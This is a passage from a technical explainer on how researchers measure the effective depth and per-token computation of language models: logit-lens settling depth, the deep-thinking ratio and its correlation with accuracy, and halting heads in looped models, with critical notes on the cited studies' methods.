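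$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}.$$

A value near 1 means the information that decides between the two answers was at that token and layer. Patching is more precise than skipping a layer because it changes only what differs between the two stories. Skipping a layer also gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training, which can make the skipped layer look more important than it is.

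### The second half of the stack

Csordás and colleagues applied most of these tests to Llama 3.1 70B, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions. Several measurements changed near the middle of the 80 layers. The layers' outputs became much smaller relative to the residual stream, except in the last few layers. Cosine similarity went from mostly negative to positive, and the logit lens predictions began to approach the model's final prediction. Skipping a layer beyond this point had little effect on the layers above it and hardly any on later tokens. The correlational and interventional tests agree, which makes the evidence for a change near the middle much more convincing than any single test would.

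But skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping one in the first half. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers mostly refine the probabilities of the next token, each fairly independently, and do not produce intermediate results for other layers to build on.

Such refinements can matter a great deal in a long trace. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell gradually, but accuracy on AIME problems was near zero with a tenth of the layers removed. Removing two layers by one common method raised the share of traces with long verbatim loops from 10% to 100%. They also removed single layers from another reasoning model, s1.1-7B, and found that nearly every layer mattered on the AIME problems.

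This may be partly because small errors accumulate. If removing a layer derails the text at one token in a thousand, a one-token answer is almost always unaffected, but a 5,000-token reasoning trace has less than a 1% chance of avoiding this. A layer that seems unnecessary for short answers can therefore be essential for reasoning.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use more of their layers on harder problems. They calculated depth scores for MATH problems at each difficulty level and for MQuAKE questions that require combining different numbers of facts. With 20 examples per level, the score didn't rise with difficulty in either set. Deeper models seem to spread similar work over more layers. When the researchers trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, layers at the same relative depth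 matched best. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

Some models don't follow this pattern. Qwen3-32B used all its layers, though the early ones seemed to work separately until about layer 40, where the model began to combine information from earlier tokens. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports higher depth scores, with one exception, for models that started with fewer layers and gained more during training. Effective depth therefore depends partly on training, so an operator can't assume that one model's figure applies to another.

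### Harder benchmarks and reasoning models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned the curves from these tests into single numbers. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each model they located three layers:

- where cosine similarity, averaged over layers and their two parts, changes from negative to positive
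- where the divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- where the top five tokens of the lens and of the final prediction first overlap by more than 30%

The effective depth ratio is the effective depth divided by the total number of layers. The benchmarks were HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday description), GSM8K, and the much harder AIME 2024.

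| Model and test | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, divergence | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, top-five overlap | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| R1-distilled 32B, cosine similarity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| R1-distilled 32B, divergence | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| R1-distilled 32B, top-five overlap | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

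Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more of their depth on harder tasks, and that reasoning models don't use more of their depth than other models. The second finding fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models add computation by generating more tokens. Estimated effective depth depends far more on the test than on the benchmark. On HellaSwag, the cosine test puts the effective depth of Qwen2.5-32B at layer 43 of 64, and the overlap test puts it at layer 61. No row of the table varies by more than about four layers between benchmarks.

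Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable, and some results cannot be taken literally. For the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence test gives 0.75 on HellaSwag, 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on AIME 2024, which would mean the model needs only two of its 28 layers for school math. A single spike in the curve can distort the result of a rule based on half the maximum. Tests this coarse could easily miss a shift of two or three layers, so the absence of a trend is weaker evidence than the nearly constant ratios suggest.

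In all three 14-billion-parameter models, the cosine test gives higher ratios on both math sets (0.65 to 0.69) than on HellaSwag (0.56 to 0.58), a pattern the overall conclusion omits. But the ratios are no higher on AIME 2024 than on GSM8K, so the difference may have more to do with mathematical text than with difficulty.

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) applied the overlap rule to questions about tables. Most models stabilized after 75% to 90% of their layers, and finetuning on tables hardly changed this.

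### One answer token at a time

Curth and colleagues used the family stories from the first section, which let them control difficulty much more tightly and measure a single answer token. At each layer, they used the logit lens to read the probabilities of 14 possible answers, such as "aunt" or "grandson". They tested 100 stories of each length.

Four larger models reached an answer earlier on easier stories: Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. The smaller models without this pattern were also bad at the task, so there was little successful reasoning to locate.

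A model can rank the correct answer first at an intermediate layer and then lose it by the last layer. On ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct relation first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers, but in only 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the prompt lacked the chat format used in the model's training. A test that only compares each layer with the final output would have missed the correct answers at intermediate layers.

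Causal patching gave some evidence that longer chains of relations occupy more layers. As the chain got longer, restoring the original word at its own position stopped working at an earlier layer, which means that the word's information had already moved to other tokens. In the simplest stories, where all relations except the altered one were between siblings, this information also reached the answer token earlier, but it did not in stories with more varied relations.

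The researchers then finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, which made the adaptation clearer. When they updated all the weights, correct answers emerged in later layers for longer chains, especially in the larger models. Finetuning with only limited changes to the attention weights produced no such shift in the logit lens results, but patching still showed that the models used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

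The fully finetuned models, however, lost their ability to model ordinary text and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 steps, which the less heavily finetuned models could handle. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that uses all its layers on chains of the lengths it was trained on has none left for longer chains. A general-purpose model also needs layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens, which may be why it adapts less.

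### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues think that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. Averaging can hide much of such an effect. If a solution has 300 tokens and a harder problem requires five more layers at 20 of them, the average rises by only a third of a layer.

The mix of words also affects the average depth. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. Words like "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5, but nouns, verbs and adjectives only around layer 20. When Pythia recalled a three-token fact such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The average depth could even fall on a harder problem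 if its solution contains more connecting words and punctuation.

Curth and colleagues repeated the cosine test on their own stories. With pretrained models the results were mixed, although the logit lens had shown differences on the same stories, so the control over difficulty is only part of the explanation. The definitions also differ. The depth score counts a layer's effect on later tokens, so it doesn't rise if a model uses extra layers only to get the current word right.

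A measurement restricted to one token may still show no adaptation to the question. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the layer where a model's final choice rises most in the ranking of multiple-choice answers. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, this was layer 25 for both commonsense and graduate-level science questions, even though accuracy at that layer was 87% on the commonsense questions and 40% on the science questions. A plausible explanation is that the model converts its choice into a letter at this layer, whatever the question. The ranking is also an average over 100 questions per set, so it could hide differences between individual questions.

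Models do use more layers for some small, well-defined tasks. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), patching showed that a model had largely assembled two-token words by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6.

The evidence suggests that pretrained models divide their layers in much the same way for every question, with modest shifts at particular tokens. The finding that average depth stays the same across a whole benchmark is compatible with such shifts, but it makes it unlikely that models use many extra layers throughout a hard solution.

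### What effective depth says about one question

Effective depth doesn't change the executed computation, because all the layers run. If an operator multiplied the token count by an effective depth ratio to estimate the useful computation, the result would depend mostly on the test used to measure effective depth. The estimate would also leave out the upper layers' computation, although long reasoning fails without those layers. If the ratio is about the same for every question, it cancels out when the operator compares two answers from the same model.

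A narrower comparison is more promising. In the invented contract example, an operator with the weights could turn reasoning off, make the model complete the words "The notice period is in clause", and use the logit lens to find the layer where "9" overtakes "4". The operator could repeat this on several versions of the contract with one step simplified, and on rephrased controls, to see whether the harder versions consistently take more layers at that token. Patching the clause that changed would then test whether the model uses the information at those layers. Even a clear result would apply only to that token and that way of asking.

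The same measurement is misleading if taken after the reasoning trace, because the trace already contains "clause 9" and the model may only have to copy it. The layer where "9" appears then gives some information about retrieving the answer but almost none about the 4,800 tokens it took to reach it. To account for those tokens, an operator has to measure the settling depth of each one. Typical settling depth varies greatly between models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) reports that 33% of tokens settle in the last quarter of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 85% in GPT-OSS-20B.

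## Settling depth and the deep-thinking ratio

The settling depth of a token is the first layer at which its intermediate prediction comes close to the final one. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng et al., ICML 2026) uses it to score whole outputs by their deep-thinking ratio (DTR), the share of tokens whose settling depth lies in the last layers. The paper proposes DTR as a better measure of a model's effort than the number of tokens.

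### How to compute the ratio

The calculation has five steps:

1. For each generated token, apply the logit lens at every layer l, which gives a probability distribution pₗ over the vocabulary.
2. Measure how far each pₗ is from the final layer's distribution p_L, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence Dₗ.
3. Find the settling depth c, the first layer at which Dₗ is at most g. Chen and colleagues use g = 0.5.
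4. Count the token as deep-thinking if c is at least ρL, rounded up, where L is the number of layers. They use a depth fraction ρ of 0.85.
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of generated tokens T.

$$D_l = H\!\left(\frac{p_L + p_l}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_L) + H(p_l)}{2}, \qquad \text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil\big]$$

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is higher the more widely a distribution spreads its probability. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no possible word in common. (Chen and colleagues don't name the base of the logarithm, but they also tried a threshold of 0.75, and with natural logarithms the divergence can't exceed 0.69.)

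Suppose a model with ten layers generates "The sum is 13." as five tokens. The table gives invented divergences for each layer.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 | 4 |
| sum | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 | 7 |
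| is | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |
| 13 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0 | 9 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0 | 3 |

Since 0.85 × 10 rounds up to 9, only layers 9 and 10 count as late. "13" is the only token that settles there, so the DTR is 1/5, or 20%. The result is sensitive to g. With g = 0.25, "sum", "13" and the period would all settle at layer 9 or 10, raising the DTR to 60%. With g = 0.75, the DTR would be zero.

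### What counts as settled

A threshold of 0.5 is permissive. If the final layer is certain of one word, an earlier layer comes within 0.5 once it gives that word a probability of about 30%, regardless of how the other 70% is distributed. A token can therefore count as settled while a different word is still the top prediction.

Another weakness is that settling depth doesn't reflect later changes in the prediction. For the period in the table, the prediction comes close to the final one at layer 3, moves away again at layer 5 and returns only at the last layer, but the settling depth is 3. Chen and colleagues try to make the definition stricter by comparing g with the lowest divergence up to each layer instead of the divergence at that layer. The settling depth stays the same, because both values first drop to g at the same layer.

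In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) require the divergence to stay below the threshold at every later layer. Under their definition, the period settles at layer 10 and the example's DTR doubles to 40%. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* uses a third definition, the layer from which the top prediction no longer changes. It reports that 85% of tokens settle late in GPT-OSS-20B, but this figure is not a DTR because it uses that different definition and counts tokens that settle in the last quarter of the layers rather than roughly the last seventh.

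Chen and colleagues' formula for the logit lens multiplies the residual stream directly by the output matrix, while Yauw and colleagues normalize the stream first, as is standard. To compare scores with published ones, an operator has to match all these choices.

Chen and colleagues also misdescribe the effect of the depth fraction ρ. They write that a lower ρ is stricter and reduces the ratio, but by their definition a lower ρ makes more layers count as late, so it can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, the late layers start at layer 20 for ρ = 0.8 and at layer 23 for ρ = 0.95, so every token that counts as settling late at 0.95 also counts at 0.8. Their plots fit this too, since the scores stay above about 0.2 when ρ is fixed at 0.85 but come close to zero when it varies up to 0.95. The error is probably only in the wording, because a few lines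 later they correctly call 0.9 and 0.95 overly restrictive.

### The correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested DTR on eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond. Each variant answered every question 25 times. For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, the researchers sorted the responses by DTR into five equal-sized bins and correlated the bins' DTR with their accuracy. They did the same for token count and several measures of confidence.

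| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Negative in how many of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | −0.594 | 29 |
| Token count, reversed | 0.594 | 3 |
| Log probability of the chosen tokens | 0.527 | 5 |
| Entropy, reversed | 0.571 | 4 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| DTR | 0.687 | 2 |

Both negative results for DTR are on AIME 2024, with −0.657 for Qwen3-30B and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. All the confidence measures were also negative for Qwen3-30B on that benchmark, so the cause may be something unusual about those responses rather than a fault in DTR.

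DTR's lead over preferring short answers comes from one model at one setting. GPT-OSS-120B at low effort was more accurate when it wrote more on three of the four benchmarks. Without its four results, reversed token count, which ranks shorter answers higher, averages about 0.75 and DTR about 0.68. Chen and colleagues object that one would decide to reverse the sign only after seeing the data. This is a fair objection for a new model, though they also cite earlier studies in which the shortest traces were often the most accurate.

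Correlations over five bins are also coarse. They measure how closely the five points follow a straight line, not how much accuracy changes. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort has a correlation of 0.962 on GPQA Diamond, but its accuracy ranged only from about 60% to 70% across the bins. With five individual data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 correlations do. This test is somewhat strict, because each bin averages many responses and is more reliable than a single data point, but differences like 0.80 against 0.73 for a single model still mean very little.

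The correlation also depends on how one measures the distance between predictions. On the same GPQA responses, it fell from 0.962 to 0.012 when Chen and colleagues lowered g to 0.25. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, it went from 0.869 to −0.698 when they replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a related but asymmetric measure. They plausibly attribute this to numerical instability. But if late settling reflected effort in any strong sense, reasonable ways of measuring it would probably agree better.

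### Why longer answers are more often wrong

Much of the negative average for token count (−0.594) may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than worse reasoning in longer responses. As Chen and colleagues describe them, the bins mix responses to all the questions in a benchmark. Hard questions tend to produce long traces and wrong answers, so the longest bin will contain mostly hard questions and have low accuracy even if extra reasoning never harms performance.

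Part of the paper avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same question. For each question, Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses and took a majority vote among the shorter half and among the longer half. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the shorter half was more accurate on all four benchmarks, but only by 0.1 to 4 percentage points. With the small Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the gap was 1.5 to 10.6 points. Longer attempts at a given question seem to be worse, but for the larger model the effect is much weaker than the correlation across questions suggests.

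GPT-OSS-120B writes longer traces and is more accurate at high effort than at lower settings. Token count can therefore correlate positively with accuracy across effort settings while correlating negatively among answers at any single setting.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also separates comparisons between questions from comparisons between attempts. On grid puzzles from the H-ARC collection, five reasoning models wrote longer traces for puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But the models and the people differed in whether their longer attempts tended to succeed. A long trace can thus indicate a hard puzzle, a failing attempt or both, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

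The same problem affects DTR. If its correlation with accuracy comes mainly from differences between questions, DTR is high on easy questions and low on hard ones. An operator who reads it as effort would conclude that the model puts the least effort into the hardest questions. Chen and colleagues validated DTR only against accuracy, so they can't rule this out. Testing for it would require questions of known difficulty, such as the family stories in which Curth and colleagues controlled the number of steps.

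### Choosing between answers with Think@n

Chen and colleagues also used DTR to choose between responses to the same question, so differences between questions don't affect the comparison. Their method, Think@n, starts n responses and stops each after 50 tokens. It calculates the DTR of these beginnings, completes the half with the highest scores, and takes a majority vote among the completed answers. They compared it with a majority vote over all 48 responses and with the same procedure using self-certainty instead of DTR. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

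| Model and benchmark | Vote over all 48 | Self-certainty | Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 73.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
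| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote in every case and generated about half as many tokens. Nearly all of the saving comes from dropping half the responses early. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B used 307,600 tokens per question for all 48 responses. Completing a random 24 and cutting the others off at 50 tokens would take about 155,000, and Think@n took 155,400. A vote over 24 random responses would have been the most useful comparison, because it would test whether DTR picks better responses than chance would. The self-certainty results help a little to answer this, since they show that dropping half the responses can lower accuracy.

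Think@n's gains are small. Each mathematics competition has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and Think@n never gained more than that on any of them. The averages also vary between runs. Chen and colleagues report the full vote's accuracy on AIME 2025 as 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another. Still, Think@n was never worse in eight comparisons, which would be somewhat surprising if DTR carried no information.

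It is odd that 50 tokens are enough, because reasoning traces usually begin by restating the problem. Both example traces in the paper start by describing the circles in a geometry question. The model has hardly begun solving the problem by then, so a DTR calculated on these tokens can't reflect how much computation it used for the solution. Longer prefixes also didn't improve accuracy on AIME 2025, which was 94.7% with 50 tokens, between 92.0% and 92.7% with 100 to 2,000, and 94.0% with the whole response. These differences amount to less than one question, so they don't show that 50 is the best choice.

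Other papers disagree about how early such signals appear. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) sampled 512 responses per question from Qwen3-8B and compared the self-certainty of correct and incorrect ones. The two groups were almost the same at the beginning, and a clear gap opened only after around 2,000 tokens. In contrast, *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) reports that small models' confidence in their early reasoning steps already predicts whether the answer will be correct. Neither paper tested DTR, but their findings are a reason to repeat the 50-token result with other models before relying on it.

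Using a short prefix saves computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, using the logit lens to read a full distribution at the 31 layers below the last takes about 33 billion operations per token, twice as many as the forward pass.

### A ratio is not an amount

The model runs every layer on every token, regardless of the token's settling depth, so DTR doesn't measure executed computation. It doesn't isolate the useful computation either, since the layers above the settling depth still produce keys and values that may be useful for processing later tokens.

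DTR also doesn't account for the length of a response. Chen and colleagues show two responses from GPT-OSS-120B to the same AIME question. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a DTR of 19.0%, and the incorrect one, which ended in a guess, has 27,724 tokens and a DTR of 13.9%. The model put more effort into the correct response as measured by DTR, but the incorrect response contains over five times as many deep-thinking tokens (about 3,850, compared with about 710).

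The clearest evidence against reading DTR as a measure of effort is that it fell when Chen and colleagues raised the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, even though accuracy rose on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at high effort, so each token needs less revision in the late layers. They also point out that a longer response increases the ratio's denominator, but this can't fully explain the drop, because adding tokens lowers the ratio only if a smaller share of the new tokens than of the existing ones is deep. Chen and colleagues accept that DTR may not be comparable between models or between settings of the same model.

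The experiments in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* support treating a higher DTR as a moderately good sign that an answer is correct, when comparing responses from one model at one setting. This is a narrower use than the one in the paper's lay summary on the ICML website, which presents the measure as a way to tell whether an AI is really thinking hard or just being wordy.

### The kind of text may drive the score

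Whether a token settles late depends partly on its type. In an answer that Chen and colleagues plotted layer by layer, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign and the letter of the chosen option settled late. The number 13 settled earlier once it had appeared, presumably because the model could copy it. The early settling of function words fits what Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens.

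DTR can therefore change even if the model handles each type of token the same way. Suppose 40% of the tokens in formulas are deep, compared with 10% of those in ordinary sentences. A response with 13% of its tokens in formulas then has a DTR of 0.13 × 40% + 0.87 × 10% = 13.9%, and one with 30% has a DTR of 19%. These are the scores of the incorrect and the correct response to the AIME question, so a difference in the share of formulas would be enough to produce them. A long, failing trace may well contain more sentences in which the model doubts itself or repeats an earlier result, and these would lower its DTR.

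Yauw and colleagues found a different pattern when they calculated settling depths for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used the same two thresholds as Chen and colleagues, on 200 problems each in school mathematics, programming, logic and common sense. Between 46% and 76% of all tokens were deep, and the most common deep tokens were spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". They conclude that too many tokens count as deep for the measure to be informative by itself.

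This is not quite a contradiction, because when more than half of all tokens are deep, the most common tokens will top the list even if they are deep less often than others. Yauw and colleagues' stricter definition of settling also raises the share of deep tokens, and the models were different. They also marked the 1% to 3% of tokens whose final activations had the strongest statistical link to the correct answer, and on average 82% of these were deep. That is above chance, but not by much when up to three quarters of all tokens are deep.

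The pattern also seems to depend on the subject and the training data. *Dancing Tokens* had six models write about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. In the dense models, the share of parameters above the average settling layer differed between subjects by a factor of up to 1.8. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examined looped models that keep iterating until a token's state stops changing. Numbers needed the most iterations in a model trained on simple children's stories, but fewer than words in a model trained on educational web pages.

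None of these papers repeated the comparison between DTR and accuracy, so that result still rests mainly on the original experiment. A replication should control for the kind of text, which is not difficult. An operator can sort tokens into a few classes, such as numbers, symbols, function words and other words, and calculate how often each class is deep in a reference set of responses from the same model. If s_k is the share of class k in a new response and r_k is its usual rate of deep tokens, then

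$$\text{DTR}_{\text{excess}} = \text{DTR} - \sum_k s_k\,r_k.$$

In the example with formulas, the excess is zero for both responses. A positive excess would mean that tokens settled later than is usual for their class, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues want to measure. It still would not distinguish a number the model had to work out from one it copied, so the operator may want a separate class for words and numbers that already appeared in the text.

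### Confidence and the path of the activations

The confidence measures in the comparison use only the model's final predictions, so they need no logit lens. Entropy and self-certainty are both averages over the generated tokens:

$$\text{Entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad \text{Self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p_t).$$

Here pₜ is the final distribution for token t, u is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Entropy depends mostly on how the model divides probability among the few likely words, whereas self-certainty weights all words equally and so depends mostly on how little probability the model assigns to the unlikely ones.

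Confidence doesn't measure effort well, because a model can be certain of an answer either because the question was trivial or because it has just generated 20,000 tokens checking it. It is more useful for deciding where to use computation. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu et al., 2026) drops low-confidence traces during or after generation. The paper reports up to 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 with 512 traces per question, and up to 84.7% fewer generated tokens than completing every trace.

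Confidence also indicates different things depending on where in the trace it is measured. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates differences between questions from differences between answers to the same question. It uses certainty early in the trace to decide how many samples a question should get, and certainty over the last 500 tokens to weight the votes. With 256 traces, this weighting improved on an ordinary majority vote by about one percentage point. Separating the two kinds of difference would also be a good test for DTR, since its correlation with accuracy mixes them.

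DTR tracks how a prediction changes across the layers at one token. Another approach is to track how activations change along the trace, from one token or sentence to the next. According to Chen and colleagues, *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) uses these changes in hidden states to predict whether the answer will be correct. Like DTR, this method is tested against accuracy.

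*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared the shape of this path with difficulty instead, and corrected for the length of the trace. On Codeforces programming problems, the path became more direct as difficulty rose in reasoning models, but hardly at all in the baseline models. The relation also held among correct answers alone and, more weakly, among incorrect ones. On a second set of problems, called SAT, the baseline models showed the relation too, so it wasn't specific to reasoning models there. The path still doesn't measure an amount of computation, but this study's design is closer to what a measure of effort needs, because difficulty, length and correctness vary together and a simple correlation can't separate them.

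### Why DTR can vary when effective depth does not

Hu and colleagues found that a model's effective depth is about the same on easy and hard benchmarks. This is compatible with the finding that DTR differs noticeably between two answers to the same question.

Averaging over tokens hides this variation, and it can also hide extra layers used at a few tokens of a harder problem. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so a token is deep if it settles at layer 31 or above. If deep tokens settle at layer 33 on average and all others at layer 27, raising the DTR from 13.9% to 19.0% moves 5.1% of the tokens up by six layers and increases the average settling depth by only 0.3 of a layer. The tests that Hu and colleagues used are too coarse to detect such a small shift.

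The cutoff can also exaggerate small shifts. If many of a model's tokens settle around layer 30, just short of the cutoff, a shift of one layer makes them all deep, and the DTR jumps although the computation has hardly changed. The same shift would barely change the DTR of a model whose tokens mostly settle around layer 20. Plotting the distribution of settling depths for a response shows which case applies, and takes no extra computation once the depths are known.

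## Models that choose how much to compute per token

Some models, unlike an ordinary transformer, don't run every layer on every token, so the amount of computation they execute varies from token to token. A token's recorded stopping point isn't always a reliable measure of that computation, because in practice the model can still run all the remaining layers on the token.

### Where a token can stop

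In layer exit, developers train several layers to predict the next token, and the model stops a token's forward pass at the first of these layers whose prediction is confident enough. This resembles a logit lens, except that the exit layers are trained for it. A token that stops at layer 12 has no keys and values for layer 13 and above, but later tokens may need them there. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) reports that some systems copy the token's last state into the skipped layers and compute the keys and values from that, which uses up part of the compute saved.

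In mixture-of-depths models, a small router sends some tokens through a block of layers, while the others skip it. When developers train the model, they fix the share of tokens that go through the block. Computation therefore varies between tokens, but the total hardly varies between texts of the same length, so a hard question gets about as much computation as an easy one of that length.

Looped models apply one block of layers several times. The 370-million-parameter models that Wu and colleagues trained at Apple have four layers before the loop, four in it and four after it. With the maximum of eight iterations, a token goes through 4 + 8 × 4 + 4 = 40 layers. Because every iteration uses the same weights, the model can stop after any of them.

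Many looped models use a halting head to determine when to stop processing a token. This small added layer gives the probability of stopping after each iteration. The idea comes from Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), which Alex Graves proposed in 2016 for recurrent neural networks. ACT adds up the halting probabilities, stops when the total reaches a threshold, and penalizes the network for each step. PonderNet (2021) turned the probabilities into a distribution over stopping times and trained the network to make a usable prediction at each possible stopping time.

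### From probabilities to a stop

Let λₜ be the head's probability that a token stops after iteration t if it is still running. The probability that it stops exactly there is

$$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{u<t} (1-\lambda_u).$$

The last iteration T gets whatever probability remains. The expected number of iterations is the average Σ t pₜ, but a running model needs a definite stopping point. The usual exit rule adds up the probabilities and stops at the first iteration where the total reaches a threshold q:

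$$N = \min\Big\{t : \sum_{u \le t} p_u \ge q\Big\}.$$

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a token that has a 33% probability of stopping after the first iteration, 15% after the second and 18% after the eighth. The values for iterations 3 to 7 in this table are invented to match their average of 3.7 iterations.

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
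| Probability of stopping there | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Running total | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 90%, the token runs all eight iterations, because the total is only 82% after the seventh. Any token with more than 10% of its probability on the last iteration would do the same. With a threshold of 50% the token would run three iterations, and with 30% only one. The probability-weighted average is 3.7 iterations in every case.

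### Expected, realized and batched iterations

Wu and colleagues counted three things for each model: the iterations the head expects, the iterations the average token runs under the exit rule (realized iterations), and the iterations a server runs when it generates 32 sequences together (batched iterations). The 370M models gave these results:

| Training loss | Exit threshold | Expected | Realized | Batched |
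|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 90% | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| Per-step | 30% | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |

The mixture loss blends a token's states from all iterations, weighted by pₜ, and scores only the prediction made from the blend. The per-step loss scores a prediction after every iteration and weights each score by pₜ. A model trained with the mixture loss has never had to predict from a single iteration, and it does so badly. When Wu and colleagues gave the output layers only the last state instead of the blend, the 370M model's error rose by 0.175 bits per byte of text. For comparison, their smallest and largest models differ by 0.24 bits, and the largest has nine times as many parameters. The same change made no real difference to the model trained with the per-step loss.

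The mixture model still performs poorly with a lower threshold. At 50%, it ran about three iterations per token, but its error was 0.17 bits per byte higher than that of a model without a halting head that ran the same number of iterations.

The per-step loss also had to be adjusted, with a stronger penalty for stopping late. The loss mostly improves the iterations that already have a high stopping probability, so with a weak penalty, the head shifted toward stopping at later iterations during training. Tokens then ran for more than six of the eight iterations even at a threshold of 5%. The per-step model in the table had the stronger penalty.

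Another cause is that the exit rule stops at a percentile of the distribution, which can be above or below the average. The mixture model's tokens ran twice as many iterations as expected under a 90% rule, while the per-step model's tokens ran fewer than expected under a 30% rule. Because the thresholds differ, comparing the two rows doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

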